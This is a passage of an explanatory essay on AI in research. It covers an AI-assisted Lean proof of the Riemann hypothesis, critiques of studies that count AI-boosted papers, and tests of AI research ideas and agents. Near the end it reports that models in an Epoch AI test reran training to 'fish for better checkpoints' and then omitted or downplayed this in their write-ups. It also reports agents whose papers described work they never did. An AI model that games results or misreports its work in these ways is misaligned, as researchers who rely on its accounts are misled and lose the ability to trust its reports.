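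The proof took months of repeated attempts guided by an expert, according to an article by Konstantin Kakaes that Torres summarises. Kakaes contrasts it with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. So Etingof and Gerovitch's "within an hour" describes some AI mathematics, but not this proof.

The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain Lean and its main shared library of formal mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They used four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier. One test was whether the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted carefully. Another was whether the code compiles, and dozens of people reported that it did.

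The communities then used two independent comparison tools to make sure that the code proves that statement and not a similar-looking one. Last, they ran the proof through several separately written checking programs, in case one had a bug that let a false step through. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a further check, completed on 21 November on computers at the University of Waterloo. All the files compiled, and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checking program found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and lemmas) the theorems depend on.

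To accept the result, a mathematician has to trust one short statement and a few programs. Pagel (2026) writes in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that no human has read the 17 million lines.

### Knowing that, knowing why and using the idea

A much simpler theorem shows what is missing. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 4² = 16. Two lines of algebra prove it. The formula holds for *n* = 1, and adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, to *n*² gives (*n* + 1)². Anyone who checks the algebra knows the theorem is true.

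They may not know why until they see a picture of 16 dots arranged in a square. Starting from one corner, the first dot is a square on its own, the next three form an L-shaped border around it, the next five form a border around those, and the last seven complete the square. Each border adds the next odd number of dots and makes the next larger square.

The picture also helps with other problems. A cube of side n grows in the same way to side n + 1 when a shell of 3n² + 3n + 1 small cubes covers three faces that meet at a corner. The running totals of 1, 7, 19, 37 and so on are therefore all cubes. Someone who knows only that the algebra is correct has no particular reason to think of this.

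In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), himself a medallist, recalls looking at these same numbers when he was about 11. He was trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and wanted to show that the difference between successive cubes is never a cube. He failed, but noticed that taking differences of the differences produces a simple pattern. When a teacher later covered the topic, he understood it much better than he would have otherwise.

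People know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not much more. Knowing this changed few minds. Pagel notes that computers had already confirmed the hypothesis for the first 12 trillion relevant cases and that almost nobody thought it was false. Knowing that it is true is still useful because mathematicians have spent a century proving theorems that begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true". They can now drop the "if" without anyone having to understand the proof.

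Rubinstein has begun to explain why the hypothesis is true in a guide he wrote with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which he calls a work in progress. The guide derives the hypothesis from an inequality about a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that follow from published theorems. It then reduces the inequality to 13 further hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright. The guide shows readers where the difficult part of the argument is but doesn't yet fully explain it.

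It is even less clear whether the ideas will help elsewhere. Pagel thinks the code almost certainly contains new links between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, but says nobody knows where or what they are. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so there is a lot to look through. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

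People can reuse a result without reusing the idea behind it. Anyone, including a model, can cite a theorem from Alpöge's library in a new Lean proof without looking at how the theorem was proved. Adapting the method to a problem that the theorem doesn't cover requires working through its proof. Models may do this without any person understanding how, in which case the idea would be used in new mathematics without adding to people's understanding.

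### Thurston's account of progress

In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, another Fields medallist, made the best-known case for counting understanding as the product of mathematics. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He rejected the common picture in which mathematicians produce definitions, theorems and proofs, and more theorems mean more progress.

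He gave the derivative as an example. It can be understood as the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object, a rule for manipulating symbols, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and in several other ways. All of these agree with the formal definition, but someone who knows only one will struggle with problems that another makes easy. This understanding exists in people's minds and in researchers' conversations, and only part of it gets into print.

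Thurston also discussed an early computer proof, in which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a huge calculation to show that four colours are enough for any map. The proof caused a long controversy. Thurston thought that few people seriously doubted the theorem, and that critics were dissatisfied because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that it was correct. Many mathematicians have reacted similarly to the 17 million lines.

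The part of the essay most relevant to AI is about Thurston's own speed. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and mathematicians told him they were advising others not to enter it because he was "cleaning it out". He believed that interesting questions remained. He blamed his papers, which were too hard for outsiders to learn from, and his own failure to see that colleagues wanted understanding more than answers.

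When he moved on to the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, he proved theorems more slowly and spent much of his time explaining the background and his ways of thinking. A large community grew around the subject, and other people proved many of the later results.

This is one mathematician's explanation of what happened in two fields, and the second might have attracted more people anyway. But it is a case of correct theorems arriving faster than a community could absorb them, long before AI could have been the cause.

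### The medallists' argument

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Three days later the 25 medallists published their declaration. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. By September Tao was criticising companies for racing to build powerful autonomous systems whether or not society benefits.

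The argument of the declaration runs roughly as follows:

1. The main goal of mathematics is human understanding. Solving problems is a tool for reaching that goal, and a proxy for it.
2. The proxy used to work well. Solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, and other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until students could learn it from a textbook.
3. AI can now produce solutions without this process.
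4. New ideas become fully alive only if mathematicians develop them and pass them on. People learn to do that partly by working on problems themselves.
5. AI companies solve famous problems as a benchmark for their models, which is not the same goal.

The medallists conclude that the companies' push to solve problems harms mathematics, but they write that AI could improve and speed up real study. They think the outcome will depend largely on the people who control AI.

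Not every mathematician accepts the first premise. Leiden University (2026) quotes one of the medallists, Peter Scholze, saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding. Gowers places mathematicians on a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want to understand and value problems because they lead to understanding. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and did not want to tell a large share of his colleagues, or himself, that their temperament was wrong.

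The Riemann proof is strong evidence for the third premise, although it came ten weeks after the declaration. The fifth premise is hard to dispute, and the mathematician M. Levent Doğan, in a reply published by Proofs and Prompts, considers it almost too obvious to mention. He also thinks it understates the responsibility of universities, which have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

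Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them alone. A proof that nobody understands adds a fact without changing what people understand. Mathematics ends up worse off only if the proof displaces something that people would otherwise have learned or done.

A faster proof might use up a problem that would have taught people something. Gowers agrees with the medallists that people learn a lot from problems they fail to solve. But a solved problem can teach a beginner as much as an open one. Gowers learned from trying the case of cubes, which Euler had settled more than 200 years earlier, because he didn't know it had been solved. Solved problems work less well for doctoral students, who need a new result to graduate and can easily look up whether somebody already has the answer.

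AI proofs might also discourage people from becoming mathematicians, as Thurston's theorems discouraged people from studying foliations. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley by Ken Ono, a mathematician who now works for an AI start-up, two days after OpenAI's announcement. He told about 150 students and academics that some of them might be entering a profession that would no longer exist, and the audience reacted angrily. Aaronson wrote that he did not expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem ever again.

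These are reactions to a shock, and they don't show that fewer people will study mathematics. Etingof and Gerovitch say some young people are having second thoughts, but they expect demand for mathematicians to continue. Several of their reasons are about jobs rather than understanding: universities change slowly, students still want human teachers, and donors have endowed some posts that can only go to mathematicians. Those posts would at least keep some people who can read the proofs.

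Another possibility is that mass-produced correct proofs could bury mathematicians in reading, a worry that applies to papers in every field.

### Solved problems, explanations and free time

At the end of October, mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London to discuss this, with more than 750 people attending online. Ben Green, who organised the meeting with Jon Keating, opened it by saying that mathematics might be heading for a golden age but that "much of what we value is under threat", according to Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* Those more hopeful than the medallists have given three main reasons.

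One view is that a solved problem is progress whether or not anyone understands the solution. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully digested. The classification of finite simple groups, proved without AI, takes up thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. Nguyen therefore sees formally verified AI proofs as an addition to the mathematical toolkit. He compares them to satellite navigation, which nobody regrets even though it made finding longitude at sea, once a great scientific problem, trivial for people with no expertise.

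The comparison works for people who need only the answer, as a sailor needs only a position. They include engineers who rely on a theorem and number theorists who can now drop an unproved assumption from a result. It doesn't work for someone who wanted to know why the theorem holds. Nguyen calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury", which is close to the opposite of the medallists' first premise, and no evidence about AI could settle which of them is right. The classification of finite simple groups is also only a partial parallel, because people wrote every part of it and somebody therefore understood each part at some point.

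The second reason for hope is that AI can both find and explain proofs. Doğan questions why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving in other ways. Rubinstein's guide is some evidence that AI can already help explain proofs. The 164-page first version came out the day after Alpöge's announcement, and the 265-page second version came out a day later. Without AI, nobody could have written so much about an unfamiliar proof in two days.

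The guide also shows the limits of this so far, because it does not yet prove any of the 13 hypotheses. Even if a model could turn the 250,000 pages into a superb 500-page book, a number theorist might take months to work through it, and by Thurston's standard progress happens only when people do. A good explanation can greatly reduce that time. This is probably the largest time saving still available in mathematics, but nobody has measured how much time AI explanations save compared with human ones.

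The third reason is that mathematicians who spend less time on proofs can spend more on understanding. Etingof and Gerovitch hope the profession will move away from an "ownership culture", in which careers depend on who proved what first. People could explore the new results, interpret them and write better explanations. They could also repair and formalise the existing literature, and work in research laboratories where groups think together and check AI output carefully.

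Mathematicians may not spend the time they save on understanding, though. As long as departments count papers, a mathematician who saves a month on one proof has a good reason to spend it on another. There are no figures yet on how mathematicians have used the time.

Some mathematicians therefore want to change what their field rewards. Grant Sanderson (2026), who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, accepts in *If math is more than proof, we need to better celebrate* that proofs have become a worse proxy for understanding and asks what should replace them. He suggests giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit traditionally given for proving open problems.

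Explanations are harder to grade than proofs because no program can certify that an explanation makes a theorem clear. Models can also write explanations, so a written explanation may soon be no better than a proof as evidence of what its author understands. To avoid this problem, Etingof and Gerovitch would rely less on papers in hiring and teaching, and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. That would take a lot of time. A hiring committee can skim 200 publication lists in a day or two, but an hour of mathematical conversation with each candidate would take five working weeks.

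## What rising paper counts show

The largest studies of AI and research output count papers, because papers are much easier to count than explanations are to judge. But a rise in papers per author can overstate or understate the time saved, even when AI caused the rise. If a researcher works the same hours on equally demanding papers, posting 36% more of them means that each takes about 27% less time. She might also be working longer hours, posting drafts she would once have kept to herself, or splitting one study into two, as Ines could have done. If she spends the saved time on making one paper better, it adds nothing to the count.

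### How Kusumegi and colleagues counted

The best-known study, by Kusumegi and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), covers 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024. About 1.2 million were on arXiv, 676,000 on SSRN and 221,000 on bioRxiv.

Kusumegi and colleagues inferred AI use from word choice in abstracts rather than asking researchers whether they had used it. For each archive, they took 2,000 papers a month from January to October 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and had GPT-3.5 rewrite the abstracts. The originals and rewrites gave them the typical word frequencies of human and AI text. For each later abstract, they estimated the mixture of the two that fitted best. They flagged a paper as AI-assisted if it appeared after December 2022 and the estimated AI share of its abstract was above 10%.

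They then followed 168,553 authors who each posted at least four papers between 2018 and 2021. They counted an author as an "adopter" from the month of their first flagged paper onward. They compared adopters with authors who had no flagged papers, assigning each of these a random adoption month. After adoption, adopters' monthly output rose relative to the comparison group by 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The arXiv figure excludes the core AI fields, which were growing quickly anyway. Including them raises it to 47.6%.

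A simpler statistical model gives 0.83 extra papers a year on arXiv, 0.66 on bioRxiv and 0.55 on SSRN. Authors in the sample averaged 2.38, 1.65 and 1.83 papers in 2022, so these are gains of very roughly 35%, 40% and 30%. The arXiv estimate is close to the headline figure, but the SSRN estimate is half the headline figure, which was the largest, so the SSRN result depends a good deal on the choice of model.

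Co-authorship could also distort the count, because a paper with ten authors adds one to each author's total and makes all ten adopters. Kusumegi and colleagues got similar results when they divided credit for each paper among its authors, and when they counted only papers on which a person was first or last author. The association between adoption and paper counts was positive in 138 of 148 arXiv fields, and larger for authors who were probably writing in a second language.

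The gains are surprisingly large for the tools of the time. The data end in June 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents, and Kusumegi and colleagues think language models had helped mostly with writing. Writing took Ines 8 of her 60 days, so if AI had done all of it instantly, she could have completed about 15% more projects. Many real authors spend longer on writing, and some were already using AI for code. But producing 50% to 60% more papers would require cutting the time per paper by a third or more, so part of the gain probably has another source.

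### Complex prose as a sign of quality

Editors and reviewers have often taken sophisticated writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They measured complexity with a standard formula that gives higher scores to texts with longer sentences and longer words. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since 2023 had passed peer review and appeared in a journal or at a conference by June 2024.

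Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, and when promotional language was measured instead of complexity. The reversal was much weaker for sentence length alone, so the effect comes mainly from vocabulary.

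This result compares AI-assisted papers with one another, so it does not mean that they are worse on average than other papers. The model may have done most of the writing in the most complex ones, and authors who leave the most to a model may also have put less work into the research. Anyone counting papers therefore can't easily correct the count for quality by looking at how well the papers are written.

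### How a gain can appear when AI does nothing

In May 2026 the economists Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet raised a more serious problem with the estimates of output. Their *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* showed that the method would find a gain even if AI had no effect, because it uses the same papers to date AI adoption and to count output.

Suppose that each month, a random 50 out of 100 authors post two papers each, while the other 50 post none. The average is one paper per author, and AI doesn't change that average. Suppose the detector is also useless and flags one paper in five at random. In a typical month, 18 of the 50 authors with papers will have at least one flagged, so they will be counted as adopters. The remaining 82 authors have 64 papers between them, or 0.78 each.

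The month before an author's adoption never contains a flagged paper, so future adopters average only 0.78 papers in that month. The months after adoption can contain flagged papers, so the average returns to 1 and output appears to rise by 28%. The comparison group does not remove this error, because its members never have a flagged paper and so average 0.78 both before and after their random adoption date.

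This can happen even when nobody's output is rising. If a researcher's output is already rising, perhaps because several projects are ending at once, the apparent gain can be larger because the detector also has more chances to flag a paper just as the busy period begins.

Renault and colleagues derived a general formula for the false gain, assuming that papers arrive independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson distribution):

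apparent output after adoption ÷ output in the month before = 1 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the detector flags any given paper. If it flags one in five, the false gain is 25%. The formula does not include the detector's accuracy, so even a perfect detector would create the problem. In simulations with no real effect, the method produced a significant gain 99.8% of the time, compared with 4.9% when adoption dates were random.

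They then rebuilt the arXiv part of the study from public records and replaced the AI detector with rules that could not possibly detect AI use. The table converts their results to percentages.

| What made an author an "adopter" | Apparent gain in output |
|---|---|
| A paper flagged by the AI detector | 43% |
| An abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find" | 45% on average |
| A random flag on 10% of papers | 17% |
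| A random flag on 20% of papers | 36% |
| A random flag on 30% of papers | 55% |
| A paper flagged by the AI detector before ChatGPT existed | 12% |

In the version that the journal *PNAS* published in August, Renault and colleagues also reversed the detector, counting authors as adopters when they posted a paper that looked human-written. Output still appeared to rise. They point out that using a different detector or a stricter threshold, as the original study did in its checks, cannot solve the problem because it only changes how many papers get flagged and the size of the false gain that results.

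### The reply

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, accept that this artefact exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. They also think the random flags exaggerate it. Any rule that flags papers catches prolific authors more often, and authors the AI detector had identified as adopters were 1.3 to 1.5 times over-represented among those flagged at random. If AI had raised their output, the random flags would have picked up some of that gain. A real AI effect can't explain the 12% gain from before ChatGPT, although that is the smallest figure in the table.

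For a fairer test, Kusumegi and colleagues flagged papers at random, at the same rate as the detector (14.7%). Researchers the detector identified as adopters still gained about 13% more after adoption than those identified by the random flags (95% confidence interval 7% to 18%). With a stricter threshold, which flagged 5.4% of papers, the difference was about 20%.

They also tried comparisons in which the unusually low month before adoption could not create a gain. One compared the output of authors flagged during 2023 in the first half of 2024 with their output in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17.3%, or 25.1% with the stricter threshold, while the same comparison on data from before ChatGPT found almost no change. This comparison has no control group, so the gain includes the effect of anything else that raised submissions between 2022 and 2024.

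In another comparison, Kusumegi and colleagues matched newly flagged authors with people who had posted the same number of papers that month but had no flagged paper so far. The gain in papers posted was about 7%. The researchers treat this as a lower bound on the association because some of the matched authors took up AI later, which makes the difference smaller. They also found that authors who showed more signs of AI use in one quarter posted more papers in the next.

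The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Renault and colleagues do not argue that AI has no effect on output, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI causes the increase. Their numbers are also close. Judging by the table's rows for 10% and 20%, random flags at a rate of 14.7% would produce a gain of about 26%. Output with the detector's 43% gain is about 14% higher than output with a 26% gain, almost the same as the 13% in the reply.

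The dating rule therefore seems to account for around half of the original arXiv gain, and possibly more. The estimates for bioRxiv and SSRN use the same rule, so they are probably too high as well. The remaining association on arXiv is between 7% and 25%. None of these checks rules out the possibility that some of it comes from busy people taking up AI sooner.

### Studies that measure AI use differently

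*The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the dating problem by looking for AI use in US research grants rather than in the papers themselves. It takes grants that started in 2023 and 2024 and counts the publications that followed, comparing grants held by the same investigator and allowing for their size and field. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) with more AI involvement led to more papers, but the increase was smaller than in Kusumegi and colleagues' study and consisted mostly of papers that were not "hits". Grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) showed no detectable relationship.

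An investigator who used AI for the grant text may not have used it for the research, and one or two years is too short to see most of a grant's output. But investigators wrote these grants before the papers, so publishing more papers could not have affected who was counted as an AI user. The association becomes smaller at one agency and disappears at the other.

Simple comparisons between users and non-users produce much larger numbers. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study by Hao and colleagues of 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences, in which researchers who used AI in their work published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. Hao and colleagues also found that the range of topics narrowed. The comparison doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's speed, because scientists who take up new computational methods probably differ from others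 in funding, field and ambition.

A study of generative AI in the social sciences, described in ProMarket, found larger effects in economics and psychology than in sociology, and larger effects for people early in their careers. Men and women gained about equally. The researchers think the true effects are probably stronger than the ones they observed, but the true effects would be weaker if the most productive people were the first to use AI.

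### The materials study that MIT disowned

For about six months, people who wanted better evidence could cite what looked like a large randomised experiment. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large American company that gave 1,018 of its scientists an AI tool for designing new materials, choosing at random which teams got it first. According to the preprint, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and the company's product innovation rose by 17%. It also reported that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

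As described, the study avoided most of the problems with counting preprints. The company knew exactly when each team had received the tool, the teams had not chosen it themselves, and the outcomes included new products as well as documents. The preprint received a lot of press coverage, and the prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science contacted Acemoglu and Autor with doubts about the work, and they took the matter to MIT. After an internal review, the university announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", or in the truth of the research. It asked arXiv to withdraw the preprint and said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at MIT. It gave no details of the review's findings, citing student privacy.

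This is a reason to discard any confidence gained from the preprint, but it isn't evidence that AI fails to help materials scientists. The case also shows how much readers had relied on data that only one person could see. Renault and colleagues could test the arXiv estimate because the underlying records are public, but nobody could test the preprint's results from an unnamed company's laboratory.

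### A registered trial with economists

A randomised trial of AI and research output is now planned to run until 2028. *Evaluating an AI-Powered Research Development Tool for Academic Productivity and Well-being* tests RefereeAI Suite, which gives detailed feedback on draft papers. Polanco-Jimenez and Sevilla (2026) registered the trial in January, naming their outcomes in advance so that they cannot later pick whichever look best. The original plan was to recruit 128 participants, mainly PhD students and junior female economists, and finish on 30 June 2028. The main outcomes were the numbers of papers submitted and published, and satisfaction with work and with work-life balance.

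The AEA RCT Registry (2026), a public record of economists' trials, shows that the plan changed considerably in April, before the new start date of 11 May. The target is now 504 participants, all PhD students or economists within five years of their doctorate. The outcomes now include counts of journal rejections without review, invitations to revise and resubmit, and working papers (the economists' equivalent of preprints) that participants circulate. Participants are randomly assigned to get the tool immediately or after 12 months. Those who wait work as usual and can use ordinary chatbots.

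Random assignment avoids both the dating problem and the self-selection of keen users, at least for the first year. Measurement is planned to last 24 months, but both groups will have access during the second year. An economics paper can take several years to get from first draft to publication, so the trial will have a better chance of detecting a change in working papers than in published ones.

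The trial may also miss a small effect. With 504 people, a trial like this can reliably detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more (standard deviation measures how much people normally vary). If junior economists average one working paper a year with a standard deviation of one paper, a quarter of a standard deviation is a gain of about 25%. The trial would probably miss a gain of 7%, the lowest of Kusumegi and colleagues' estimates.

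Like METR's study of two Claude models, the trial compares one kind of AI help with another, so it won't show how much people gain from AI as a whole. The registered outcomes also don't include total hours worked. If the group with the tool produces more papers, it may have worked faster or put in more hours, though a fall in satisfaction with work-life balance would suggest more hours.

Invitations to revise are a better measure of value than paper counts, because an editor and reviewers have judged the work worth improving. But journals have limited space, so one participant's invitation may take a place that would have gone to someone outside the trial. Castellacci and colleagues mention a simulation in which the first people to use AI gain, but acceptance rates fall for everyone as submissions grow. A trial with 504 economists could find a real advantage for its participants that would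 mostly disappear if all economists had the tool.

The plan also includes a quality score from 0 to 100, which the tool's own "Editor Agent" will assign to papers from both groups with the group labels hidden. Participants who have spent a year revising their drafts to meet the same software's standards will probably score well. The registration acknowledges this and describes the score as a measure of "algorithmic compliance", not scientific validity.

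Some of the most useful feedback could lower the paper count. A PhD student who drops a fatally flawed draft because of the tool's feedback may save months of work, but the trial's data would show one fewer circulated paper.

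## Whether AI assistance produces better ideas

To find out whether AI leads to better ideas, someone has to judge the ideas themselves rather than count papers. A student who drops a flawed draft has judged an idea well but publishes one fewer paper. People also mean several things by a better idea.

An idea is novel if nobody has proposed it before, and sound if its reasoning holds up and the planned test could answer the question. It is important if the answer would change what other people believe or do, and fruitful if it leads to further questions, methods or results. Ines's plan to remove near-duplicate sentences from training data is sound and easy to test, but not very novel, and nobody will know for years whether it was fruitful. A plan to sort the training sentences by their last letter is probably novel, but almost certainly not worth testing.

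Reviewers can judge a proposal's novelty fairly well by comparing it with the papers they know. They find it much harder to tell whether the idea will work, because the flaw that explains why nobody has tried it may not show up until weeks into the experiments. Ratings given before the experiments therefore tend to favour proposals that sound new.

Picking the best-rated ideas makes this worse. Suppose a model writes 1,000 proposals that all deserve 5 out of 10, and the errors in their ratings have a standard deviation of one point. The top-rated proposal will score about 8 even though it deserves only 5.

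### Ideas rated, then carried out

In the best-known comparison of AI and human ideas, from 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write proposals for research on language models. *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas* describes how they gave the model one of seven topics, such as bias or factuality, and ten related papers. Each proposal had to include a motivation, a step-by-step plan and a backup plan. Forty-nine experts wrote proposals on the same topics, and 79 experts rated the proposals without knowing which ones the model had written.

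On a ten-point scale, the AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and the difference could easily be chance. A third group, made up of the AI ideas that one of the researchers judged most promising, scored 5.81 for novelty and 5.34 overall. This group most closely matches how a scientist would use an assistant. The human proposals may have been a fairly weak comparison, because the experts considered them only about average by their own standards.

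In 2025 the same team tested whether the ratings would change once researchers carried out the ideas. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI idea (24 projects) or a human one (19 projects). Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a four-page paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Ratings of novelty, excitement and effectiveness, and the overall score, fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones. The AI ideas lost their earlier advantage, and the human ideas scored higher on many of the measures.

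The 43 projects show that the first round of ratings was too high for the AI ideas, but they are too few to establish that the human ideas were better. Even the novelty scores fell further for the AI ideas than for the human ones. Testing an idea doesn't change how new it is, so the original scores must partly have measured how new a proposal sounded.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now several generations old, but newer models seem to have a similar weakness. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature as of 2025 and compared their more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers published in the same four areas in 2026. The models chose much the same tasks and methods as the researchers but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success. The AI ideas that matched no human paper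 did worst, which suggests that most were poor ideas rather than opportunities that people had overlooked.

This comparison somewhat favors the human ideas. Those ideas came from 2026 papers, so they had already been tested, and most of the ones that failed were never published. The AI proposals had not been screened this way. A fairer comparison would use the proposals that researchers wrote in 2025, including the ones they later abandoned.

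### Agents with an open question

Most of a project's ideas come after the proposal, when the first experiment fails and someone has to decide what to try next. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on this stage by giving them the central question of a finished paper that had not yet been made public, so the agents could not look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the question, could grade the result.

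They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of new data differs too much from the data a model can handle. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for running experiments.

The agents did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions, and nearly all of them had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They complained of badly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, and nearly unreadable prose.

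The agents' problems began after they had formed their initial hypotheses, which both authors said resembled their own early approaches. The agents tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got weak results and gave up. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction much after that. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

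The agents also made poor use of criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in any round of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the claims more accurate but didn't make the papers more interesting.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so the result is probably not specific to one model. It covers only questions that had taken good researchers months, and an agent might do better on a smaller question.

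A broader test had equally poor results. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for following up a paper and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The fields included plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that conflicted with its own records.

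The scientists had provided the direction, so these failures provide little evidence about whether agents can choose good questions. A researcher who gave one of these agents a good idea would usually have got back a paper she could not trust. But meeting all the conditions is a strict standard, and a paper that met most of them might still have been a useful start.

### Epoch AI's missing invention

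Kirgis and colleagues relied on experts' opinions to judge results, while Epoch AI used a numerical measure. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for post-training, the stage in which developers improve a model that has already learned from a large body of text. The agents had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared their gains with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

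GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on GPUs, the chips used to train models. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. Accounting for the slowdown reduces this to 15%, and Sol seems to have got this result by copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

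Both models reported more than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show they had identified that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that some of its repeats were "to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left out its own.

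SDPO was a demanding comparison, because Epoch AI chose it knowing that it had worked. Two leading models failed to invent anything as good when asked, but most human researchers with the same computers and no internet would probably have failed too. The test therefore does not show that the models' ideas were worse than a typical researcher's.

Two newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so they did not need to invent anything. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by building on part of SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several disappointing experiments, even though the method was known to work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had similarly given up on their best hypotheses. An agent that gives up on good ideas this way will have trouble producing good research even if someone else supplies the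 ideas.

### Where agents beat experienced researchers

In another experiment, agents did better than people who knew the subject well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, making things up, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs). Benchmarks already existed for all ten.

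Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one GPU, and got a score. The agents could see each other's results. They could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method did not count if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

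For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, taking up to eight hours each. Chen and colleagues implemented these proposals and scored them the same way. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, so they had not simply learned to pass the tests they were given.

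However, the researchers got one attempt each and never saw a score, while the agents' best result was the highest of roughly 150. Taking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good a method is. Chen and colleagues therefore take the result as evidence that agents can supply promising methods in numbers that people can't match, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 they paid the researchers, and not as a direct comparison of people and AI.

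Because the agents made many more attempts, they could have won even if their ideas were worse on average. Suppose one in 50 of an agent's ideas is very good, compared with one in five of a researcher's. With 150 attempts, the agents would have a 95% chance of finding at least one very good idea, while four researchers with one attempt each would have a 59% chance. The best method would then usually come from the agents, even though each researcher's idea was ten times as likely to be very good.

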